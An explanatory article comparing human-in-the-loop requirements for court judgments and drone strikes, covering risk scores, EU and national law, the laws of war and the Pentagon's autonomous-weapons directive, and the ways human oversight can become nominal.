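# Human-in-the-loop requirements for court judgments and drone strikes, and when they make outcomes worse

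## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a machine's output may not take effect until a human has decided or approved it. Such rules now cover prison sentences, police identifications and drone strikes. Engineers first used "the loop" as shorthand for the process that a control system runs. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems by whether they contained a human. Lawmakers later borrowed it. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, has collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of such algorithms, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey of the law on human oversight.

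The rule is appealing because a judge or an officer might notice when a machine is wrong about a person, and because somebody ought to answer for a decision that takes away liberty or life. But requiring a human doesn't guarantee that they will notice the error or that they can fairly be held responsible for the decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually distinguish three positions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined them for robotic weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon can select a target and fire only on a human command. A human is on the loop if the weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody can step in. Courts can use machines in the same three ways, though one of them is rare in practice.

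Sentencing in Wisconsin keeps a human in the loop. Judges there may consult COMPAS, a program that produces a risk score, which is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The score has no effect until a judge pronounces sentence. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Crootof and colleagues quote, the state's supreme court described the program as one tool among others and left judges free to use parts of its assessment and reject the rest. Among weapons, an example is the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the drone can recognise and track targets by itself but that an operator must make the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

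Anduril has also marketed the Altius with a human on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the whole mission and the operator intervenes only if something goes wrong. Many air-defence systems have a similar mode. Courts have no well-known counterpart, but suppose that a court's software issues payment orders in undefended debt claims at five o'clock each afternoon, and that a judge can remove any order from the list before then. If the judge spends the day in a hearing and never opens the list, the software issues every order.

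England and Wales have taken the human out of the loop for one kind of criminal conviction. Since 7 November 2023, provisions of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* have allowed an accused person who intends to plead guilty to receive an electronic notice and agree to a conviction online. JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure* (2022), written while the bill was before Parliament, explained that a standard penalty is fixed in advance and no magistrates' court holds a hearing. The bill limited the procedure to certain minor offences that carry no prison term, according to Fair Trials (2022), a defendants' rights group. Among weapons, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy an enemy radar without further instruction since the early 1990s.

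People are involved even with these machines. Someone chose where to launch the Harpy, Parliament created the online procedure, and the defendant agreed to use it. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase "human in the loop" but consider it misleading, because humans design every such system, choose its data and carry out its conclusions. They also use it broadly, to include people whom military writers would describe as on the loop. The three labels describe only who can act during the individual decision.

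Where that decision starts and stops is partly a matter of choice. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving, but only supervises, and so is on the loop, if the process is keeping distance. The same ambiguity applies to the unmanned aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly beside piloted fighters, where the pilot picks the manoeuvre and the aircraft carry it out. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The labels work well enough once a rule names the decision it governs, such as imposing a sentence or firing a shot, so these examples don't justify DiNapoli's conclusion that the Pentagon should drop the vocabulary.

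The Altius can operate in two of the three positions, and Anduril and its customers choose which, so engineering doesn't determine the position either. A legislature can therefore regulate the choice, even when the hardware is capable of more independence than the law allows.

### Deciding, approving, vetoing and reviewing

Knowing where the human sits still leaves open what the human does there. Four different acts go under the name of human involvement.

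| Act | What the human does | What happens if the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding afresh | Weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, with the machine's output as one item at most | There is no decision |
| Approving | Says yes or no to a proposal the machine has made | The proposal has no effect |
| Vetoing | Stops an action the machine is about to take | The action goes ahead |
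| Reviewing | Re-examines a decision that has already taken effect, usually because someone complains | The decision stands |

In the strict sense, a human-in-the-loop requirement means that a human must make or approve the decision. A human who can veto decisions but doesn't have to approve them is "on the loop". Review on appeal can take place even if no human took part in the original decision.

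Approval and veto both let a person stop the machine, but they differ when the person doesn't respond. If an operator is asleep, overloaded or cut off from the radio, an approval rule blocks every attack, while a veto rule lets every attack proceed. Neither power lets the human start something the machine did not propose. That requires the power to override, which means replacing the machine's decision with a different one. If bail software recommends release, a judge who can override it can order detention instead. A judge with only a veto can reject the recommendation, but someone else must then decide what happens to the defendant.

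Review after a decision often depends on the person affected asking for it. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) described a plan in Estonia for a program that would read the documents in contract disputes worth up to €7,000 and reach an initial decision, which could be appealed to a human judge. Under such a plan, people who do not understand the decision, or cannot spare the time to fight it, are left with the program's decision. Crootof and colleagues read the right to "human intervention" in European data-protection law as a right to this kind of later review, although the words could easily suggest a human who is present from the start. After a drone strike, the only possible form of review is an inquiry.

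### When a rule demands one act and obtains another

When officers use targeting software, a duty to decide can turn into approval of the software's proposal. The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or decide an attack to assess whether it is lawful, which is a duty to decide afresh. Armies increasingly give those people decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks options such as targets for a human who formally decides. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that an officer who authorises such a proposal has often not judged it. Her example is a civilian who joins in the fighting. Civilians lose legal protection only while they are participating, so the officer has to know what the person is doing now and in what circumstances. But the software has already filtered the data into a target profile, and the officer sees that profile without the context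 needed to interpret it. Villar calls the officer's approval a "nominal input", which falls short of the decision the law requires.

Villar argues from how these systems work and does not measure what officers do with them. She accepts that software that only displays the information it has gathered leaves room for real judgment. Whether officers exercise real judgment therefore depends on the software's design, and a rule that requires only human authorisation does not distinguish between designs.

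A judge can go from making a decision to approving a software proposal without any change in the software. The judge may have a risk score in the file and a duty to weigh it against everything else. If the judge reads the score first, looks for a reason to depart from it, finds none and signs, the judge has approved a proposal, but the order looks the same as one reached independently. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason to expect this, though how often it happens has to be measured.

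A veto can weaken in the same way. Human Rights Watch, which opposes autonomous weapons, treats a human on the loop as effectively out of the loop if the supervision is limited enough. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, another US Army lawyer, who supports autonomous weapons but agrees that oversight is worthless if the operator just approves whatever the weapon proposes.

Sometimes an organisation has good reason to give the human only a minor role. European data-protection law restricts decisions made "solely" by machines. Some scholars believe that a company can escape the restriction by adding a human with almost nothing to do, but official guidance says that the human's involvement must be more than token. Crootof and colleagues describe the resulting incentive to hire a human for legal reasons. They also point out that the restriction applies to the last step in a chain of decisions. An earlier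 automated stage may already have determined which cases the human will see and how those cases are presented.

One survey of laws deliberately defines a human in the loop to include people who are useless in the role, because many of the laws it covers do nothing to exclude them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways these arrangements fail. It says the failures are often outside the human's control and warns that the law may make that person a scapegoat.

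### Why compare courts with strikes

Courts can take a person's liberty, and in some countries their life, and drone strikes kill people. Legal systems and armed forces have required a human to make both kinds of decision, for overlapping reasons. But the human works under such different conditions in each that an arrangement that suits one may be useless in the other. Someone writing a rule for another kind of decision, such as asylum or child protection, can ask on each point which of the two it resembles.

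Judges often have more time to decide than military crews do. A sentencing judge can adjourn for a week to get a report, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have seconds. In 2020 testimony that DiNapoli quotes, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air-defence command, told the US Senate that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events. But planners may study a building for days before they order a strike on it, and a magistrate with a long list of cases may have very little time for each bail hearing.

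Review after the event gives a defendant some protection, because a court of appeal can quash a conviction and release the prisoner, though it cannot give back the years already served. Nobody can reverse a drone strike, so later review cannot protect the people it hits. Review can still lead to compensation, punishment and better decisions about future strikes.

Courts and armies also face different opponents. The opposing party in a trial works openly, under rules, and may challenge the machine's output, which helps the court find mistakes. An opposing army hides, deceives sensors and jams the radio link through which a human would give or refuse permission. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones carried software that could correct their course and complete the attack after losing the pilot's signal, according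 to Just Security. Requiring live human approval at the moment of firing would give the enemy another reason to cut the signal.

Last, the two settings differ in how much anyone learns about whether a decision was right. A court learns whether a defendant it released came back for trial, but not what a defendant it detained would have done. After a strike, the people who could identify the dead may be dead too, or on the other side of a front line, and the force that fired often holds the only video. Undiscovered errors can't be counted, which limits what can be known about both the human's contribution and the machine's.

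### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive three purposes for human control from the main objections to autonomous weapons. The human should act as a fail-safe against breaches of the laws of war, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent, rather than an artificial one, makes the decision. Much the same purposes apply to courts, where human control should reduce errors, make a person answerable for the outcome, and ensure respect for the person it affects.

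Crootof and colleagues offer a longer list of nine roles, which includes some that no legislator would put in a preamble:

- Corrective: the human catches factual mistakes, adjusts a sound general answer to unusual circumstances, or counteracts bias. Their example of adjustment is a doctor who knows that the patient refuses blood transfusions when the software assumes that one will be available.
- Resilience: the human takes over, or shuts the system down, when it breaks.
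- Justificatory: the human gives reasons that the affected person can accept or contest.
- Dignitary: a person, and not only a machine, deals with the person concerned.
- Accountability: someone bears legal or moral responsibility.
- Stand-in: the human's presence shows that the authorities have done something about the risk.
- Friction: the human slows the process down.
- "Warm body": the human keeps a job.
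- Interface: the human connects the system with the people who use it.

These roles can conflict. The friction a human adds may be welcome before a sentence is passed but fatal in air defence. Keeping professionals employed helps them but may not help the people they judge. Making a human accountable risks leaving an operator who has little real control to take the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the people who built or bought it. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Some roles also have nothing to do with accuracy. A legislature might want a human judge at sentencing even if the human made slightly more mistakes, because it thinks the defendant is owed a human judge.

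Judging whether a human-in-the-loop requirement works therefore requires knowing its purpose. The requirement is counterproductive when the human makes outcomes worse by the standard that justified it. For example, a reviewer whose job is to reduce errors may introduce more than they correct. An officer's signature that is supposed to establish responsibility may instead obscure who made the decision.

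If requiring a human regularly makes outcomes worse for some kind of decision, the law could merely allow human involvement instead. It could also adopt a prohibition of intervention, which forbids humans, such as a judge or an officer, to override or veto the machine in an individual case. The legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed such a ban where human involvement would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in force, though they thought it easy to imagine one.

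## What the law requires of humans in court judgments

No known law forbids judges from overruling a machine, and most laws on the subject require human involvement. How much they require varies. Some reserve the decision for a judge, some require only that people be able to oversee the software, and others restrict only decisions made without any human involvement. Judges can comply with most of these rules without thinking about the case, and few of the rules make anyone responsible for checking whether they did.

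### Rules that reserve the decision to a judge

France has some of the strictest wording. Article 47 of its Data Protection Act covers court decisions that involve assessing someone's behaviour, such as sentences. The rule took shape in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no CL104* (2018), which the deputy in charge of the bill proposed in committee. The amendment bars courts from basing such decisions on automated processing of personal data that is meant to evaluate aspects of the person's personality. For all other decisions with legal effects, it bars only those based on automated processing *alone*.

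Because of the word "alone", a company can satisfy the second sentence by having an employee take a real part in the decision. The first sentence can't be satisfied that way, so a French judge who sentenced someone on the basis of a personality score would break the rule even after spending a week on the file. The French rule therefore works more like a rule of evidence than a human-in-the-loop requirement, because it keeps one kind of material out of the judgment. It doesn't cover software that finds precedents, because such software doesn't evaluate anyone's personality. A court of appeal has only the written reasons to go on, so it can't tell whether a judge saw a score, followed it and left it out of those reasons.

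French law is less strict about officials. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale listed exceptions to the general ban, including contracts and individual administrative decisions. In the Sénat, some senators proposed an amendment to limit the exception for officials. They argued that an algorithm can miss circumstances that nobody programmed it to consider, so it should decide only cases that call for no discretion. This test could also be used for other kinds of decision, though people will disagree about which cases call for discretion.

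China's rule is broader, but it is a judicial policy, not a statute. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide in place of the judge in any case, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI output only for reference, may stop using AI at any time, and remain responsible for the judgment.

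The same document tells courts to build software for almost every stage of a case, including reviewing evidence and drafting legal documents, and systems that warn of deviations from usual adjudication standards. A judge who is free to ignore the software's suggestion may hesitate to do so if it triggers a warning that court managers can see. The Supreme People's Court says the results are only a reference for managers too, but it provides no separate check on whether judges feel free to depart from them. An atlas of criminal-justice technology from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes training in these tools as neither mandatory nor systematic and finds no Chinese legislation specifically on AI in criminal proceedings.

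Virginia legislators dropped a record-keeping requirement from a bill on AI tools in criminal cases. The sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on tools he considered biased and opaque, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a qualified human to review and approve a tool's recommendation before anyone used it in a decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. It also required a record of the recommendation and of the human's reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. The version the House passed required only that a human make the final decision and that the tool not be its sole basis, according to a summary by VPAP (2025), which tracks Virginia politics.

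The governor then proposed further changes. The current law, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), covers more decisions than the original bill did, including prosecution and the supervision of prisoners. The judicial officer or other responsible person must make each decision, and none may happen "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The current law omits the earlier duty to write down reasons. Under the statute, a judge who approves every outcome indicated by the score has still made the decision.

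A defendant in Virginia can contest the use of a recommendation only through objections that other law already permits. A defence lawyer will often struggle to frame such an objection without a record of how the judge used the recommendation. Virginia's Judicial System has its own policy to the same effect as the statute, and does not authorise any AI system that makes a decision without a human decision-maker.

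Lawyers in Europe can also argue for a human judge using Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles a person who faces a criminal charge or a civil dispute to a hearing before an independent and impartial "tribunal". In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. Lawyers could then argue that software can't be a tribunal because it can't have moral integrity.

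That is a reasonable reading, but the Icelandic case was about the irregular appointment of a human judge, and the Court had no reason to consider software. Even if "tribunal" means human judges, Article 6 does not require a tribunal to act first. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case about a minor traffic offence, the Court accepted that an administrative authority may impose a penalty if the person can then take the case to a proper tribunal. A state could therefore let a machine impose small penalties and have human judges hear the cases of people who object.

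### The European Union's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act regulates the software more than the judge. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and no article of the Act turns this one into a ban on automated judgment. The binding part is Annex III, point 8, which classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar systems for arbitration and other alternatives to court.

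The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, classifies systems that draft judgments, small claims decisions or payment orders for undisputed debts as high-risk. Software that transcribes hearings, removes names from published judgments or assigns cases to judges by workload is not high-risk.

In some of the European Commission's examples, whether the high-risk rules apply depends on whether the human or the program works first, so a court can't avoid the rules simply by having someone review the program's output. If a judge writes a draft and then runs a program that points out factual questions the draft missed, the program can be exempt as long as it doesn't suggest answers, because it only improves work a human has already completed. A program that recommends whether a case is admissible can't be exempt, even if court staff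 review its recommendation later. One reason the Commission gives is that the program is close to the final decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the AI Act's high-risk categories, went out for public consultation in May 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the guidelines, unlike the Act, are not binding, and that they leave out systems used by lawyers, who do not act on behalf of a court. A judge may therefore receive a brief that an unregulated system helped to write.

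For systems that are high-risk, the main rule on humans is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of that article. Its duties fall first on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
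- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Every item on the list is something the human must be *able* to do. Article 14 does not require a judge to approve each output before it takes effect, so by the strict definition it is not a human-in-the-loop requirement. The one exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 has no similar rule for a system that drafts a prison sentence. If a judge must approve a draft, national procedural law imposes that obligation.

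Article 14 only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, and a judge who is aware of it can still be subject to it. A warning in the manual and an hour of training might satisfy this requirement. The provider doesn't have to measure how often judges accept wrong drafts, or show that the warning reduces that number.

Courts have time to prepare, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for systems listed in Annex III, including those in Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, its providers and users must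 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union also relaxed a general training duty, so organisations that use AI must take measures to help their staff learn about it but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

Once the duties apply, supervisors can inspect the software and its documentation, but they have much less power over the person using it. Article 74 of the AI Act bars market surveillance from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. This protects judges from political pressure, but it also means that no regulator may ask whether a judge read a draft judgment before signing it. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but it leaves systems for the administration of justice to national authorities.

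### Limits on decisions made solely by machine

Until the AI Act's duties begin, data-protection law is the main EU-wide limit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 11 of a separate directive on police and criminal justice contains a similar ban, with an exception for decisions authorised by law.

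The legal scholar De Cooman identifies several long-running disputes over the wording of Article 22, including whether it is a ban or only a right to object, which step counts as the "decision" when profiling has many stages, and when a decision is "solely" automated. On the last point, the *Lignes directrices relatives à la prise de décision individuelle automatisée* (2018), written by Europe's data-protection authorities in the Article 29 Working Party, require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who should consider all the relevant data.

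In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when a different company uses the score to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency to explain her score, but it declined to give the details. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Accepting this argument would have left her with nobody to question, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

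*SCHUFA* is unusual because the result depends on what people do with a score, not on who formally decides. The German court that referred the case had reported that banks refused almost every consumer loan when the score was too low. Similar evidence is available for courts. If judges detained nearly everyone whom a tool rated as dangerous, a lawyer could argue that the tool was making the decisions. But the ruling concerned credit under the GDPR, while a bail decision falls under the directive on criminal justice. The Court also set no figure for how often the human must follow the score. And judges might agree with a score nearly every time because it is nearly always right.

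The GDPR is harder to enforce against a court than against a bank, because under Article 55 data-protection authorities have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A litigant who suspects that a judge merely signed a machine's decision would have to persuade another judge of this.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with a more permissive scheme. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine if they tell the person affected, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention afterwards if the person asks for it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced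 the result.

### What courts have said about judges who use software

Appeal courts have ruled on how judges may use a machine's output. The best-known ruling is *State v. Loomis* (2016), on the COMPAS risk score in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the trial judge mentioned his high score when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check how it had reached the score.

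The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but set conditions on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in the sentence. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is a trade secret, that the score is based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

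To comply with *Loomis*, a judge must therefore give reasons that would support the sentence without the score. An appeal court can check those reasons, and the requirement protects a defendant when the judge has no reason other than the score. But most criminal files contain several facts that could support a longer sentence, so a judge who started from the score could find them afterwards and write an order that satisfies the test. Like the AI Act's duty of awareness, the written warnings depend on the judge paying attention to them.

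Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a different kind of tool in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had to decide whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from charges for treatment. He asked ChatGPT legal questions and included its answers in his judgment, which favoured the child. The Constitutional Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced him, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before consulting it. The Court nevertheless laid down principles for other judges, who must disclose their use of such tools, verify the output and never let it replace human reasoning.

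The Colombian test looks at the order of events, which reveals more about the judge's thinking than a list of independent factors does. A judge who reads the machine's answer before reaching a view may never form a separate one to compare it with. But the order is hard to prove. The Cartagena judge had made his use of ChatGPT public. If a judge concealed it, the parties would have no reason to ask when it happened, unless the court's systems kept a log.

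### Where a machine's result already binds

Some legal systems allow routine matters to be handled without a human. German courts, for example, can process payment orders automatically. A creditor submits a form stating the amount and basis of the claim, and the court issues an order with a notice that it has not examined whether the claim is justified. The debtor has two weeks to object. If the debtor objects, either side can have the dispute moved to ordinary proceedings before a judge. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforcement order, which has the same force as a default judgment. The debtor then has another two weeks to contest it.

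Nobody has to consider whether the money is owed unless the debtor objects. This saves a lot of work when the debt is genuine and the debtor has no defence, but as with the Estonian plan for contract disputes, people who don't respond are left with the machine's result. In the Commission's examples, an AI system that generates payment orders is high-risk under the AI Act, but a program that only carries out fixed rules written by people probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, even though it could issue the same order.

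Fines from speed cameras follow a similar pattern. The camera measures the speed and records the number plate, a computer matches the plate to an owner, and the owner is sent a notice. In some countries, an official looks at the photograph first. The owner can pay or contest the fine, and the chance of a hearing makes the arrangement compatible with *Öztürk*. England's online procedure for minor offences goes further because it produces a criminal conviction. It requires the defendant's agreement, whereas camera fines and payment orders can become final if the recipient doesn't respond.

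Consent is also the basis for AI in private arbitration, where the parties choose someone other than a court to decide their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international branch introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award with reasons, but a human arbitrator must review the draft, revise it where necessary and issue the award. Despite its name, the AI arbitrator keeps a human in the loop and is less automated than the German payment order.

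The human arbitrator's review matters more than a trial judge's would, because an arbitrator's decision gets little further review. American courts can set aside an arbitral award for reasons such as fraud or evident partiality, but ordinarily not because the arbitrator misread a contract. If the system misreads a contract and the arbitrator signs the draft without noticing, the losing party will usually have to pay.

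## What law and policy require of humans in drone strikes

No treaty in force requires a human to approve each shot in war, and neither does the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict puts duties on the people who plan and decide attacks. At the end of 2026, the Pentagon, Congress and the states meeting in Geneva were still arguing over how much of an attack those people may leave to a machine.

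### Duties on the people who plan and decide attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept that its core rules bind them as customary law. Article 48 requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian property from military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and attacks with a weapon that the attacker can't aim at a specific military objective. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take.

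Suppose an officer is planning a drone strike on an ammunition store next to a market. She must do everything feasible to check that the building holds ammunition. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an officer with a week to plan must check more than a crew with seconds to react. The planning officer must also choose a weapon and a time that keep civilian harm low, perhaps a small warhead at night, when the market is empty. If she still expects excessive harm, she must not order the strike. She must also warn civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances don't permit it. If a crowd gathers while the drone is on its way, the force must cancel or suspend the attack once the danger becomes apparent.

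Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If a program labels a building as an ammunition store, the officer deciding on the attack must still verify that, though she may rely on the program where that is reasonable, as she might rely on a scout. But the protocol doesn't fix when she must decide. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and doesn't limit how many shots one attack can include or how many hours it can last.

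A commander could decide at noon to send a drone into an uninhabited valley to destroy any enemy tank it finds before one o'clock. If only enemy tanks could be there, her judgment will probably still be sound at ten to one. Her judgment would be much less reliable if she sent the same drone over a town for a day, because civilians would move around and she couldn't know what would be near each tank when the drone fired. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that this uncertainty makes the rules protecting civilians harder to follow.

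The duty to cancel an attack gives some support to requiring human supervision. If nobody is watching, a new danger to civilians can't become apparent, and an army shouldn't be able to escape the duty by not watching. However, nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the law has never banned artillery for that reason. The duty supports a rule that someone should keep watching where that is feasible, which would put a human on the loop, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each shot.

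The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Proportionality is the hardest because it compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. This is a good reason for a human to make the comparison at some point, but not necessarily at the moment of firing. Sea mines have sunk ships for well over a century without anyone approving each explosion. States wrote special rules for mines, which suggests they didn't think the general law already banned them. Some lawyers argue that the duty to take precautions could require a force to use autonomy.

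### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. It applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, from design to use in combat. It does not apply to mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides by hand, including the missiles that crews guide by laser in many familiar drone strikes. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which probably leaves out stand-alone software that only proposes targets to an officer.

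The directive's categories depend mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a particular target or group | Varies; sometimes nothing | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and end an attack | Yes, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
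| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Operator-supervised weapons are formally a kind of autonomous weapon because they can select and attack a target without further input. The operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, and so has a veto and is "on the loop".

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and choose when to fire. The operator has to select either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank is too general. An operator who selects a column of ten tanks may let the weapon decide which to hit first and when, so even with a semi-autonomous weapon, a human doesn't necessarily approve each shot.

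The directive sets no minimum time for selecting a target. Designers must provide an interface that lets operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but an operator who accepts the software's suggestion in two seconds has still selected the target. Villar identified a similar problem in officers who authorise what targeting software proposes.

The directive's central rule is that designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, this rule concerns what people must be able to do. The directive never defines "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, time limit and type of target before launch, then leaving the weapon to find targets within those limits. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the commander's intended time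 and area, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a weapon to get an operator's approval, and it applies only when the weapon is about to exceed its limits.

The strictest part is the senior review, which happens twice. An autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. It needs approval again before the armed forces can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

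At the development stage, the reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. Before the weapon enters service, they look for evidence from realistic tests, including tests against what an enemy might do to it. They must verify that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

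Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment such as missiles and drones;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and ships, again only by attacking equipment;
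- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The defensive exemptions cover cases where seconds matter and the weapon isn't aimed at people. A supervised weapon that selects human targets needs both reviews, as does a weapon that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. That would include the Altius drone if the Pentagon bought it with both of the modes Anduril has marketed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A waiver leaves the rule on human judgment in force but removes the procedure for checking compliance before the weapon is used.

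The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, or even use the phrase, although many people believe it does. It permits weapons that select and attack people with no human involved after activation, provided that they pass review and comply with the law of war. A drone is operating semi-autonomously if an operator clicks on a particular truck for it to attack. If the same drone searches ten square kilometres for any vehicle of a certain model to attack, it is operating autonomously and needs senior approval. After that approval, the directive doesn't require anyone to approve the individual attacks.

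The Pentagon's statements add to the confusion. An official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a report carried by NDTV. That may accurately describe American practice, but commanders can change a practice without breaking the directive, and Pentagon leaders can replace the directive without a vote in Congress.

### American policy in 2026

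Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, fell out with the Pentagon over a requirement stricter than the directive. It supplied software for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

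Anthropic's two reasons lead to different rules. A restriction based on reliability could end once tests show that the software is good enough, while one based on the principle that a human should always make the final decision would remain even if the software improved. A supplier's terms cover only its own products, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier, so a country that wants a lasting human-in-the-loop requirement can't leave it to procurement contracts.

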